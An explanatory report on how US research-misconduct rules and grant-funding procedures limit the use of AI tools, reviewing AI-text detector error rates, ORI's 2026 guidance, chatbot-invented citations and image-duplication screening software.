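# Limits on AI use in research misconduct inquiries and funding decisions

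## What misconduct panels and funding panels decide

A misconduct panel examines whether a researcher faked, distorted or stole work. Universities normally convene these panels from academics with relevant expertise. A funding panel, which a grant-making body convenes, compares research proposals and recommends which should get money. Both kinds of panel usually report to an official who makes the final decision.

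Journals and universities now use software to look for copied images or machine-written text, and some funders use it to sort proposals before any expert reads them. In some cases the funders' software is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces text in response to a prompt. How much of this is acceptable depends on what each misconduct or funding panel has to establish and who has to prove it.

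### A misconduct case under the US rule

The main US rule on misconduct in biomedical research is Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR Part 93). It binds every institution that applies for or receives biomedical or behavioural research money from the Public Health Service, the group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised the rule in 2024, and institutions must follow the new text for allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. The preamble to *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) lists the use of AI to detect image falsification among the changes since 2005 that led HHS to revise the rule. The procedure has no role for AI, and an official or a committee makes every decision.

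The Office of Research Integrity (2025), the HHS unit that oversees misconduct cases, defines research misconduct narrowly, as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. Text-matching programs also flag some text that falls outside the definition of plagiarism, such as an author's reuse of their own earlier prose or stock descriptions of a common method. Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct either.

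*Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* sets out the stages in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of its regulations. The first stage is an assessment by the research integrity officer, who administers these cases for the institution, or another designated official. The official checks whether the allegation fits the definition, whether the rule covers the research, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to point towards evidence. If all three conditions are met, the institution must secure the records and open an inquiry. If it doesn't open an inquiry, it must keep notes that would let federal reviewers see why.

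A program's output would first have to be specific enough. A note that two identified panels in one figure seem to show the same cells would probably meet this test, but a bare score for "suspiciousness" probably would not.

The inquiry is a limited review of the evidence, and the institution must try to notify the respondent (the person under suspicion) in writing by the time the inquiry begins. Either a committee or the integrity officer, with specialist help if necessary, may conduct it. The institution has 90 days to complete it, or longer if circumstances justify it. An investigation follows if there is a reasonable basis for concluding that the allegation falls under the rule and the early fact-finding suggests that it may have substance. Nobody may make a finding of misconduct or determine the respondent's state of mind during the inquiry. The respondent can comment on the inquiry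 report, and the institution must attach the comments.

The institution must begin the investigation, which is the full examination, within 30 days of deciding that one is warranted. It must examine all records and other evidence relevant to the merits. It must also interview the respondent, the complainant and any other available person who seems likely to know something relevant, including witnesses the respondent identifies. The respondent may not attend the witnesses' interviews but must receive the transcripts.

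A draft report then goes to the respondent, along with access to the evidence that the committee considered or relied on, and the respondent has 30 days to comment. The final report has to deal with those comments. It must also include any scientific or forensic analyses, a category that would seem to take in the output of an image-comparison program. For each allegation on which the committee recommends a finding, the report must:

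- identify who committed the misconduct and which of the three kinds it was;
- state whether the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly;
- summarise the facts and the analysis behind the conclusion, and consider the merits of the respondent's explanation.

A recommendation against a finding needs a detailed rationale too. The institution has 180 days for all of this, including the final decision, unless the Office of Research Integrity grants an extension.

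The Institutional Deciding Official, who cannot also be the integrity officer, makes the final determination. The official must state in writing whether misconduct occurred, who committed it, and what the institution has done or will do about it. The written decision need not contain an argument. That argument is in the committee's report, so an official who adopts a badly reasoned report has little other justification for the decision.

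Under the eCFR's *Subpart D—Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, the federal Office of Research Integrity then reviews the institution's record and checks whether the proceedings were timely, fair and thorough enough to support the conclusions. It can close the case, seek a settlement, make its own finding or ask the institution to fill gaps. If it makes a finding, it must send the respondent a charge letter that includes the finding's basis in the record. The consequences range from a letter of reprimand to the termination of a grant. If the Office makes no finding, the institution's decision still stands.

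Misconduct cases are rare and take a lot of work. According to the Office of Research Integrity, institutions under the rule reported 124 inquiries and 121 investigations for 2023, while 6,394 institutions held the required assurances in early 2024. Most institutions will therefore have no case in a given year, and many committee members are presumably new to the work. The Office estimated that reporting and record-keeping take about 961 hours per case, or roughly half a working year for one person.

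### What the institution has to prove

The eCFR's *Subpart A—General* requires, for a finding of research misconduct, that the conduct depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, that it be committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the allegation be proved by a preponderance of the evidence.

Accepted practices include the requirements of the rule and the funding agencies, and the professional codes and norms that researchers commonly accept. A committee therefore needs people who know the field. For example, whether a biologist may brighten a whole image, or one part of it, depends on what biologists accept.

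State of mind is often the hardest thing for a misconduct panel to decide. A person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Office of Research Integrity's non-binding *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) points committees to emails from the time, file metadata, successive versions of a manuscript, and interviews. Falsifications that all support one hypothesis may indicate intent, as may a change made in response to a referee's comments.

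A departure from accepted practice does not by itself prove recklessness. Showing that the respondent should have taken more care is not enough either, unless the respondent knew of the risk in the particular circumstances. For example, a supervisor who never looked at the raw data may have been careless but not reckless.

A program that examines only the finished paper can provide limited evidence of intent. It may find a pattern of altered images too regular to be accidental, and the guidance treats the number and pattern of alterations as evidence of intent. But the program cannot read the emails or earlier drafts, or ask the respondent what happened.

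A fact is proved by a preponderance of the evidence if the committee, after weighing the evidence on both sides, finds it more likely true than not. The institution must prove misconduct to this standard. The respondent must prove any affirmative defence, and any mitigating factor that bears on the penalty, to the same standard. But whoever decides the case must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error when deciding whether the institution has met its burden. Refusing to hand over records that the respondent claims to have is evidence of misconduct, and so is deliberately destroying records after learning of the allegations. The Office of Research Integrity released separate guidance in August 2026 on cases involving generative AI.

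The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Part 93. Employers investigate under their own policies, many of which follow a model procedure from the UK Research Integrity Office, an advisory charity with no power to impose penalties. A national concordat sets out what funders expect of universities, and it defines misconduct more broadly than the American rule does, including, for example, some breaches of ethical and professional obligations. The usual standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, is the same as preponderance of the evidence. The larger difference is that no national office routinely reviews the record of each case and makes its own findings, so a UK respondent depends more heavily on the university explaining its decision properly the first time.

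### The path of a grant proposal

Funding procedures vary more than misconduct procedures, but most public funders follow roughly the same sequence. Suppose a cell biologist applies for three years of funding to study how a gut bacterium breaks down a common heart drug.

Staff at the funder first check that a proposal is eligible, meaning that it arrived on time, the applicant's institution is allowed to apply, the budget is within the limit, and the subject is within the scope of the call. Most of these checks are straightforward, but scope is harder to judge. A proposal about bacteria and heart drugs could fall under microbiology, pharmacology or cardiology, and a wrong decision can end the application before any scientist has read it.

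The proposal then goes to a few specialists without conflicts of interest, who write comments and score it against the funder's published criteria. One reviewer may think the question important and the methods sound, while another may doubt that the applicant can grow the bacterium. Some funders let the applicant reply to these reviews before the panel meets.

Next the panel compares the proposal with the others in its round. One or two members who have read it closely introduce it to the rest, many of whom work on something else. The members discuss and score it, and the scores produce a ranking. At the National Institutes of Health, scores run from 1, the best, to 9, and an advisory council conducts a second review after the panel. An official with authority over the budget then decides, and may depart from the ranking, for instance because the funder already supports two similar projects.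 Our biologist gets a letter and, in most schemes, the reviews.

A funding panel compares proposals by what they are likely to achieve, and the funder has no burden of proof. An applicant can lose without having done anything wrong, because the money ran out two places higher in the ranking. A misconduct committee decides what one person did and knew, and its answer cannot depend on how many other cases are pending. Ranking is therefore an ordinary part of a funding panel's work, but ranking researchers by suspicion does not settle anything a misconduct committee has to decide. Mistakes also cause different harms. An applicant who is wrongly rejected loses time and perhaps a career opportunity but can often apply again, whereas a mistaken finding of misconduct damages the researcher's reputation.

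### Flags, evidence, standards and reasons

People arguing about AI in misconduct inquiries and funding decisions often conflate four things that a committee has to distinguish. One misconduct case can illustrate all four.

Suppose an image-screening program marks two panels in a paper, one labelled "control" and the other "treated", as near duplicates. This is a flag, a machine's signal that something may deserve a look, and not a judgement of anyone's conduct.

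The committee then obtains the original microscope files and finds that both panels come from a single exposure of untreated cells. The files are evidence under the Office of Research Integrity's definition, which covers anything offered or obtained in the proceeding that tends to prove or disprove an alleged fact. A printout of the flag could therefore enter the record too, but it tends to prove only that the two panels look alike.

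The standard is the rule the committee uses to judge the case, here the accepted practice that an image labelled "treated" shows treated cells. It comes from the research community and the regulation, and cannot be derived from the image files, however many there are. The committee has to identify and apply it.

A reason links the evidence to the standard: "The committee finds falsification because the file shows untreated cells labeled as treated, and because the respondent's email from the day before submission shows that they knew." The respondent can dispute either point, for example by arguing that the email might refer to a different figure.

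Funding decisions have the same four parts. A program's note that a proposal may be out of scope is a flag, the proposal's sample-size calculation is evidence, feasibility is a standard, and "the study is too small to detect the effect under investigation" is a reason.

Many of the programs that raise flags are classifiers, which sort items into categories such as "suspect" and "not suspect", usually by giving each item a score. A person chooses the threshold, which is the score at which an item is flagged. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the program flags. The base rate is the share of all screened items that have the problem being screened for. When the base rate is low, even a fairly accurate program can produce mostly false alarms.

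### What reasons are for

Reasons give the person judged something to answer. A respondent has 30 days to comment on a draft report. If the draft contained only a conclusion, or a conclusion and a score, the respondent could deny it but could not show where it went wrong. A rejected applicant has less recourse, because funders commonly hear complaints about procedure, such as a reviewer's conflict of interest, but decline to reopen the scientific judgment. The reasons mostly help the biologist improve the next application, which can include a pilot culture if the panel doubted that the bacterium would grow.

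An appeal body needs reasons because it usually does not rehear the case from the start. Under the eCFR's *Subpart E—Opportunity To Contest ORI Findings of Research Misconduct*, a respondent who contests a federal finding goes to an administrative law judge. The judge reviews the existing record and rules on whether the finding is reasonable and free of any material error of law or fact. Neither side has a right to add to the record. The respondent must give detailed reasons for each denial, with references to that record. If nobody explained how the evidence led to the finding, the judge has to guess. The judge's ruling is a recommendation that the Assistant Secretary for Health may adopt, modify or reject.

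Reasons can also guide later cases, though less reliably, because Part 93 has no formal system of precedent and much of what committees write stays confidential. Still, if a committee explains why reusing a control image departed from accepted practice, later committees can follow or reject its reasoning. The Office of Research Integrity may also publish notices of its findings. A funder can read its panels' reasons in bulk to check whether they apply "feasibility" in the same way to unknown and famous laboratories.

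Written reasons commit panel members to particular claims that another person can check. That person may find a misread figure, a wrong date, or a criterion that was never in the funding call. Written reasons are not a reliable account of how the members decided, because some will have voted on an impression and come up with reasons afterwards.

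## AI-text detectors and the US rule on proof

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how closely a passage resembles LLM output. Universities use detectors in academic-integrity cases, and at least one large funder runs them on grant applications. The best commercial products now rarely flag English prose that a person wrote without help. But even a correct flag doesn't by itself prove misconduct, because the US rule doesn't prohibit writing with an LLM.

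### How a detector produces a score

A language model writes by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Many detectors turn this around: they run a finished passage through a language model and record how probable the model rated each word that the author chose. A common summary is perplexity, which for a passage of n words is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) ].

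If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because the machine chose probable words. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies across the text. The research organisation Epoch AI describes GPTZero, a commercial detector, as relying on both measures.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes two other families of detectors. "Zero-shot" detectors also use a language model's probabilities but make more elaborate comparisons, such as how predictable the same text is under two different models. Trained classifiers learn from large collections of writing labeled as human or machine. Pangram and Originality.ai are commercial classifiers. Pangram's maker says it limits false alarms by repeatedly retraining the program on difficult human passages.

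All these methods measure wording, and some people write predictably. Second-language writers tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, and Park and colleagues note that machine text often has the same traits.

A detector's score is easy to misread. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks what "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the chance that a machine wrote the text, the chance that the author used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written. The products also use different scales. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, calculated the threshold that best separated human from machine text for each product and genre. For Originality.ai, it was about 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés, so a score of 0.5 would suggest that a machine wrote a novel but that a person wrote a résumé.

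A committee would want to know the predictive value, which is the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written. This depends on the base rate as well as the detector. Suppose a funder screens 10,000 proposals, 200 of them machine-written, with a detector that catches 98% of the machine-written ones. At a false positive rate of 0.7%, it flags 196 machine-written proposals and about 69 human ones, for a predictive value of 74%. At a false positive rate of 4%, it flags 392 human proposals, and two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

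### What the error rates are

Schnell recounts the best-known evidence against detectors, a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After an AI system revised the essays, the average fell to 11.6%, so AI assistance made them look more human. Schnell warns that these figures may not hold for current systems.

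Some free detectors still mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI text. Park and colleagues tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing firm where one of the researchers works. On the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as human-written, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for a detector called Binoculars to 100% for the crudest statistical method. A detector based on the RoBERTa model had a rate of 93.1%. After professional editors corrected the English, the rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT but fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE.

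The highest of these figures are partly due to badly chosen thresholds, since the researchers used every detector without adjusting it. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces results from the RAID benchmark in which GLTR, one of the detectors with a rate near 100% in the Wordvice test, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and only 0.05% at 0.95. A higher threshold also makes a detector miss more machine text, and it doesn't help if the detector tends to score human text as more machine-like than machine text. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test on Kazakh, one widely downloaded detector generally scored texts this way and flagged 81.4% of human passages.

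Commercial detectors do much better. Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, had four LLMs write counterparts, and ran three commercial detectors and one free one on all the passages. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on the model that wrote them. The free detector flagged 95% of the human passages. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it covers news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, but no academic prose.

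Epoch AI's test fills some of that gap. It used detector versions from June 2026 on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022, a third of them scientific. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Even with no flags in 165 scientific passages, the true false-positive rate for Pangram or GPTZero on such writing could be nearly 2%, or higher because each author supplied five passages. Established scientists may also write more distinctively than a doctoral student working in a second language.

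Detectors perform worse on text that a person wrote and a machine polished. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had an LLM rewrite them. The table compares their figures for the original and polished abstracts with the results on older human text.

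| Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prose from before 2020 | 0% | 0.7% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Blogs, fiction and science from before 2022 | 0% | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| Abstracts from 2023–25, AI use unknown | 14.9% | 8.9% | Karr and colleagues |
| Abstracts from 2013–15, polished by an LLM | 64.4% | 37.6% | Karr and colleagues |
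| Abstracts from 2023–25, polished by an LLM | 80.1% | 48.5% | Karr and colleagues |

Nobody knows how many of the flagged originals from 2023–25 are false positives, because some of their authors probably did use AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of the chemistry ones. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long and academic words. But neither commercial detector flagged any of the theology abstracts from 2013–15, which suggests that a theologian's style isn't enough to trigger a flag.

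The polishing was also heavier than a grammar check, because the model was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with no limit on how much it changed. Lighter edits can still trigger detectors, or at least somewhat older versions of them. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), GPTZero flagged 64.7% and Pangram 42.6% of human texts to which an LLM had made "extremely minor" changes.

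The detectors were right that a machine had altered the wording. But in reminders of May 2026, staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Office of Research Integrity advised researchers that they may use AI tools to edit or polish text, within the policies of their institution, journal or funder. A flag therefore doesn't show whether the AI use was a kind NIH allows or a kind it objects to. Some products do label text "mixed" if it is part human and part machine. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", but that Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI use. GPTZero's rate rose only slightly with that change, but about tenfold when they also accepted its less confident labels.

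Detectors also miss text from people who try to avoid them. When Epoch AI gave an LLM five passages by a scientist and asked for something in the same style, the three commercial detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the results. Karr and colleagues put machine-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" program that rewrites text to evade detection, and over 96% then escaped both Pangram and GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram performed well against a different humanizer, so the choice of evasion tool seems to matter. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. This is plausible, but they measured how often detectors flagged text, not how often writers were punished.

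Based on these findings, a flag from one of the better commercial detectors is fairly good evidence that AI contributed to the wording of an English text, but poor evidence of how much it contributed.

### The guidance of August 2026

On 14 August 2026, the Office of Research Integrity released guidance on misconduct cases that involve generative AI. In its summary, the office tells institutions to determine whether the evidence proves misconduct "beyond the use of AI detectors alone". It also tells them to ask whether the research falls within the accepted practices of the relevant community, regardless of how the researcher used AI. Under this approach, using AI is not in itself misconduct, nor does it excuse conduct that would otherwise qualify.

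According to the consulting firm Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a detector may supply a lead under the guidance, but the committee must then evaluate the full record and decide whether the researchers did the work as they reported it. A committee may need a member or adviser who understands AI when a case involves a detector. The guidance encourages researchers to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure can support a defence but doesn't rule out a finding of misconduct. Ankura also notes that the guidance sets no minimum reliability for a detector.

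One could object that the committee needs no evidence beyond a detector's flag if 95% of the detector's flags are correct and misconduct need only be more likely than not.

The 95% is the chance that a machine wrote the passage, and machine authorship is not an element of misconduct. The institution still has to prove fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, a significant departure from accepted practice, and a culpable state of mind. Even a perfect detector would not establish any of these. The figure is also an average over everything the detector flagged, and it may be far too high for a respondent who writes in a second language or had an editor.

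The objection has some force when the origin of a text is itself in dispute. If a respondent swears that she wrote a report unaided and two good detectors flag all of it, the results bear on whether to believe her. Nothing in the Office's summary or Ankura's account bars a committee from weighing them alongside her drafts and testimony. But since the Office has set no reliability threshold, the committee would have to justify the weight it gives the results. Its report should at least name the product, version and threshold used, and give the error rate on similar writing. The version matters because, as Epoch AI points out, makers can update their detectors without notice.

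### One invented citation in two documents

The biologist from the previous section wants to study how a gut bacterium breaks down a heart drug. Suppose the proposal states that patients who carry the bacterium respond poorly to the drug, and cites a clinical study. A chatbot made up the study, and the biologist pasted in the sentence with its reference. The biologist also publishes a literature review that pools the results of 40 clinical studies, including the invented one.

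The easiest fact to establish is that the study doesn't exist. A librarian can search the databases and check the journal's contents for the year in question. An AI-text detector can't show whether a study exists, and it would miss a reference that the biologist had invented without AI.

Whether an invented citation counts as fabrication may depend on how it is used. The rule covers proposals as well as completed research, so it is no defence that the project hasn't started. But on Ankura's account of the guidance, an invented reference may fall outside the definition where references are not data or results. The citation in the proposal supports a background claim, so the committee could well decide that it isn't fabrication. In the literature review, the citation could be fabrication, because the 40 studies are what the biologist analysed and adding one that doesn't exist is close to inventing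 a patient in a clinical study.

The type of document doesn't always settle the matter, so the committee has to ask what the references do in it. Some reviews are essays that cite papers for background, and some proposals present a small survey of the literature as preliminary data. The committee also has to deal with official statements that don't quite match. Under the May 2026 reminders from NIH and the Office of Research Integrity, non-existent references presented "overtly as real" could be data fabrication, with no distinction between types of document. The August guidance, as Ankura reports it, is later and more specific, and a respondent with an invented citation in a proposal would surely rely on it.

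If the citation does count as fabrication, the committee must decide whether including it was a significant departure from accepted practice. This seems fairly easy to decide for a review that pools results, since its authors are supposed to have read the studies and taken numbers from them. The norm is looser for background paragraphs, where people do cite papers they have only skimmed. Invented references are becoming more common, but that hardly makes them accepted practice. Medical Dialogues' *AI Hallucinations and Fake Citations Threaten Trust in Biomedical Research* reports that by early 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 contained an invented reference. Most of these papers had only one or two, which fits carelessness at least as well as a plan to deceive.

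State of mind may be the hardest element to prove. If the biologist knew that the study didn't exist, the act was knowing. If not, the institution would have to show recklessness, which requires that the biologist knew of a risk, in this case that chatbots invent references. An earlier email complaining about a fake citation would be strong evidence of that, as would a chat history in which the chatbot warned that it couldn't verify the study. A biologist who had checked 39 of the references and missed one would have a decent claim of honest error. For the review, the committee would also want to know where the numbers attributed to the invented study came from. Typing them into the spreadsheet without any source would be much worse than leaving a stray false reference in the bibliography.

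The same paragraph, with the same citation, gets the same detector score whether it comes from the proposal or the review. The two cases differ in whether a reference counts as data in that kind of document, and the committee has to get that standard from the rule and from the field.

### AI use that comes to light after an award

In notice NOT-OD-25-132, NIH (2025) went further than the misconduct rule. The notice applies to applications for the receipt date of 25 September 2025 and later. NIH limited each principal investigator to six applications a year because it had found that AI tools enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round. It also stated that it would not regard an application as the applicant's original ideas, and would not consider it, if AI had "substantially developed" all or any section of it.

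NIH said it would continue to use detection technology to find these applications. If it detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity. The notice doesn't name the technology, give its error rate or define "substantially developed".

If NIH referred the biologist's funded proposal and a university committee received the case with a high detector score attached, the committee would first have to find out what the AI system did. The score won't settle this, as the figures for polished abstracts show. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosures of AI use and the author's own explanation. Ankura points out that prompts and chat histories may be stored on personal devices or with outside companies, and that some of them are transient. An institution that secures only the laboratory's own drives could miss them.

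Proof that a chatbot wrote the entire proposal would not by itself establish fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. NIH objects that such a proposal lacks originality, and the nearest category is plagiarism, which requires that the material come from another person. A language model isn't a person, but its output can reproduce what a person wrote, so the committee would need to find that person's text or idea and compare it with the proposal. Ordinary plagiarism software may not help much, since according to Ankura the guidance warns that such tools have limited ability to find plagiarised material in AI-generated text. Fabrication or falsification would require something more specific, such as pilot data that nobody collected.

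The notice is more relevant to accepted practice, which funding agencies' policies help define. An applicant who ignored a published NIH policy is in a weaker position than one who applied before it took effect. Still, breaching a funder's policy is not automatically misconduct. The committee would also have to establish who used the AI system, since several people may write a proposal and the principal investigator may not have known what a colleague pasted in.

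Under the notice, NIH may take enforcement action at the same time as the referral, including disallowing costs, withholding future awards, and suspending or terminating the grant. The notice sets no standard of proof for these measures and does not require NIH to show the researcher the detector's output. The biologist could lose the grant before a committee has given any reasons, and might not get it back even if the committee finds no misconduct.

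## Image-screening software in journals and investigations

Image-screening software searches scientific papers for pictures, or parts of pictures, that appear more than once. Publishers run it on manuscripts, and researchers run it on published work. It is probably the best argument for using software in misconduct work, because anyone can check the output. An editor, author or committee member can lay one flagged picture over the other and see whether they match, whereas nobody can verify an AI-text detector's score by rereading the passage.

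### How a program matches two images

The program first extracts the figures from a paper and splits them into panels, since one biology figure may contain a dozen photographs. It can't simply compare the panels pixel by pixel, because that would fail as soon as someone rotated or brightened a copy. Acuna, Brookes and Kording (2018), in *Bioscience-scale automated detection of figure element reuse*, describe an early method that gets around this in four steps:

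1. The program finds keypoints, which are spots with a lot of local detail, such as the edge of a cell. It describes each one with a list of numbers that changes little under rotation, resizing or a change of contrast. An average image had about 1,000 keypoints.
2. For each keypoint, it finds the two others with the most similar numbers. It accepts the nearest as a match only if its distance is at most 60% of the distance to the second nearest. This removes features that resemble many others equally well.
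3. It groups neighbouring keypoints and looks for pairs of groups with more than three matches between them.
4. It tests whether a single transformation, x′ = Ax + b, carries one group onto the other. Here x is a point's position, A rotates, stretches or skews the group, and b shifts it. The program rejects the pair if fewer than 80% of the keypoints fit or the skew exceeds 15 degrees.

The fourth step matters because single points in unrelated pictures often look alike but rarely keep the same arrangement.

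Other programs learn what to compare. In *Image Forensics*, Cicconet, Elliott and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to recognise two images as versions of each other even when one had been rotated, rescaled or partly erased. The project included staff of Harvard Medical School's research integrity office.

A program can also search a library of earlier images. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) used Imagetwin, a commercial product that then had a library of about 75 million images. False alarms can be rare in such searches. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* describes a test in which researchers added 4,604 other papers to a set of known suspect ones, and their program wrongly linked only 21 of the added papers.

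Image-screening software cannot detect some kinds of misuse. If an author takes two photographs from different parts of one tissue slide and labels them as different animals, the software will find no match because the photographs share no features. An AI-generated picture may also have no earlier copy to match. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*, the image-fraud specialist Elisabeth Bik warns that Imagetwin and its competitor Proofig have trouble detecting such pictures.

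### Two publishers' trials

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used the image-screening program Proofig at nine journals from January 2021 to May 2022. Evanko reports in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* that editors picked 1,367 of 2,220 manuscripts for screening because they contained suitable images. Proofig compared the images within each manuscript, and an editor reviewed the results before writing to the authors.

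The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) ran Imagetwin on accepted manuscripts at its 15 journals from March 2023 to March 2024. An image specialist inspected each match by eye, then subtracted one picture from the other in Photoshop (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025, *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*). Identical pixels cancel out, so a true copy leaves a black image. Staff reported only matches that passed all three checks.

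| Step | AACR, Proofig | ASM, Imagetwin |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts screened | 1,367 | 2,627 |
| Manuscripts with a duplication after staff checks | 207 (15%) | 248 (9.4%) |
| Turned out not to be a duplication | 12 | no count |
| Authors called it unintentional | 131 | no count |
| Authors had repeated the image for presentation | 58 | no count |
| No adequate explanation or data | 5, withdrawn or rejected | 6, acceptance revoked |

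The AACR categories add up to 206, one short of the total. By these figures, about 94% of the editors' queries concerned real duplications. The predictive value of Proofig's own flags must be lower, but nobody can calculate it because Evanko doesn't report how many matches the editors discarded before sending queries. ASM doesn't report this number either.

Chaturvedi and colleagues put their duplication rate at 3.9% and conclude that the problem has not grown since 2016, when a survey found problematic figures in 3.8% of biomedical papers. But they divided the 248 manuscripts with duplication by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those that Imagetwin never screened. Among screened manuscripts, the rate was 9.4%. The higher rate doesn't prove that duplication has increased, because the 2016 researchers checked figures by eye and probably missed some copies.

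The explanations deserve some caution too. ASM's authors commonly said they had left a placeholder image in a figure or reused a control image for a large experiment. Others blamed mislabelled folders. These mistakes are believable, but a dishonest author would give the same explanations, so the 131 "unintentional" cases at AACR reflect only what authors claimed. Repeating an image for presentation is deliberate but can still be harmless, for example when two figures show the same control and the caption says so.

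AACR also timed five of its editors as they analysed 27 manuscripts by hand and then again with Proofig. The average time fell from 8 minutes to 4.4, and the number of duplications found rose from 5 to 11. The editors had already seen the manuscripts by the second round, which may account for some of the gain.

### Searches of published papers

Sholto David, an independent biologist, compared software with visual inspection on a larger scale in *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023). He checked 1,540 articles, of which 715 contained relevant images, first by eye and then with Imagetwin. He found inappropriate duplications in 115 papers, 41 of which he had missed until he used the software. According to Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper* (2023), a summary of press coverage, the program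 found almost all the papers David had identified by eye, at two to three times his speed. The summary gives the number he found by eye as 63, though his abstract implies 74.

Volunteers who reviewed David's preprint pointed out that one person had judged both rounds and asked to see examples of false positives. The study shows that a careful person misses many copies that the same person accepts as duplicates when they appear side by side. It can't show what share the software missed, because it had no independent count of the duplications in the journal.

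Acuna and colleagues had worked on a much larger scale, with 760,036 open-access articles published by 2015. To keep the computation manageable, they compared only papers with the same first or last author. Most raw matches were trivial, such as repeated axis labels, so they trained a second program to pick out biological images and set a strict threshold. That kept false positives to 0.5%, but the program caught only 13.1% of the true biological matches. This filtering left 30,870 matches from 11,814 articles.

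The three researchers then graded some of these genuine-looking matches themselves after reading the captions and papers. On average, they considered 9% at least suspicious and 3.6% fraudulent, and found nothing wrong with the rest. From this they estimated that a panel would unanimously call 0.59% of all the articles fraudulent. They agreed 94% of the time on whether a match was likely fraud, but reviewers who rarely say "fraud" will mostly agree by default. A statistic that compares disagreement with the overall spread of grades was 0.48, which is only fair by the usual convention. The researchers did not release the list of papers because they feared harming careers.

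Aquarius and colleagues followed up individual papers more closely. They had planned to review animal studies of treatments for brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, but noticed copied images and investigated those instead. They marked 250 of 608 articles as suspicious, using Imagetwin, inspection by eye and other people's reports. They cleared seven after contact with authors or editors or closer study, which left 243. All but four of these had image problems, and in 133 articles an image overlapped with one in a different article. Such overlaps are very hard to find by eye.

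By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 articles and retracted 19. Seven had an expression of concern and five had an "under investigation" label, which left at least 157 with no visible action. Nine of the 55 corrected articles still had problems. The team looked closely at this field because its results seemed too good, so the 40% rate is not typical of biomedicine.

### From a matched image to a question of intent

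A true match shows that one picture appears in two places. Checking whether either label is right requires the original files, which journals often have trouble getting. In its *Expression of Concern* (2026) about a study of hydrogen-rich saline, *PLOS One* noted that a picture labelled as animals without a haemorrhage resembled one labelled as treated animals. The first author said the figure contained the wrong panel and sent a new version. The editors asked for the underlying images but didn't receive them. The explanation may well be true, but the replacement figure can't confirm it.

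When an image appears in more than one paper, how each paper describes it can matter more than the reuse itself. In a published correction to *Protective effects of atorvastatin on cerebral vessel autoregulation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) explained that some of their images were in two papers because the laboratory had done both studies at about the same time and the results applied to both. The *International Journal of Vascular Medicine* retracted a paper whose images had appeared in other articles by some of the same authors, with a different description each time. According to its *RETRACTION* (2026), the authors did not respond to a request for original data. A program could report the same kind of match in both cases, but the first looks like undisclosed reuse of real results, while in the second at least some of the descriptions must be wrong.

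Some matches bear on intent. Someone who misfiles an image usually misplaces the whole image. An accident is less plausible if someone has flipped the copy, stretched it and changed its contrast, or has pasted one patch of cells several times into a single photograph. The transformation the program calculates in its last step is useful evidence because it records how the copy differs from the original. It isn't conclusive, since people also rotate and resize panels to fit a page.

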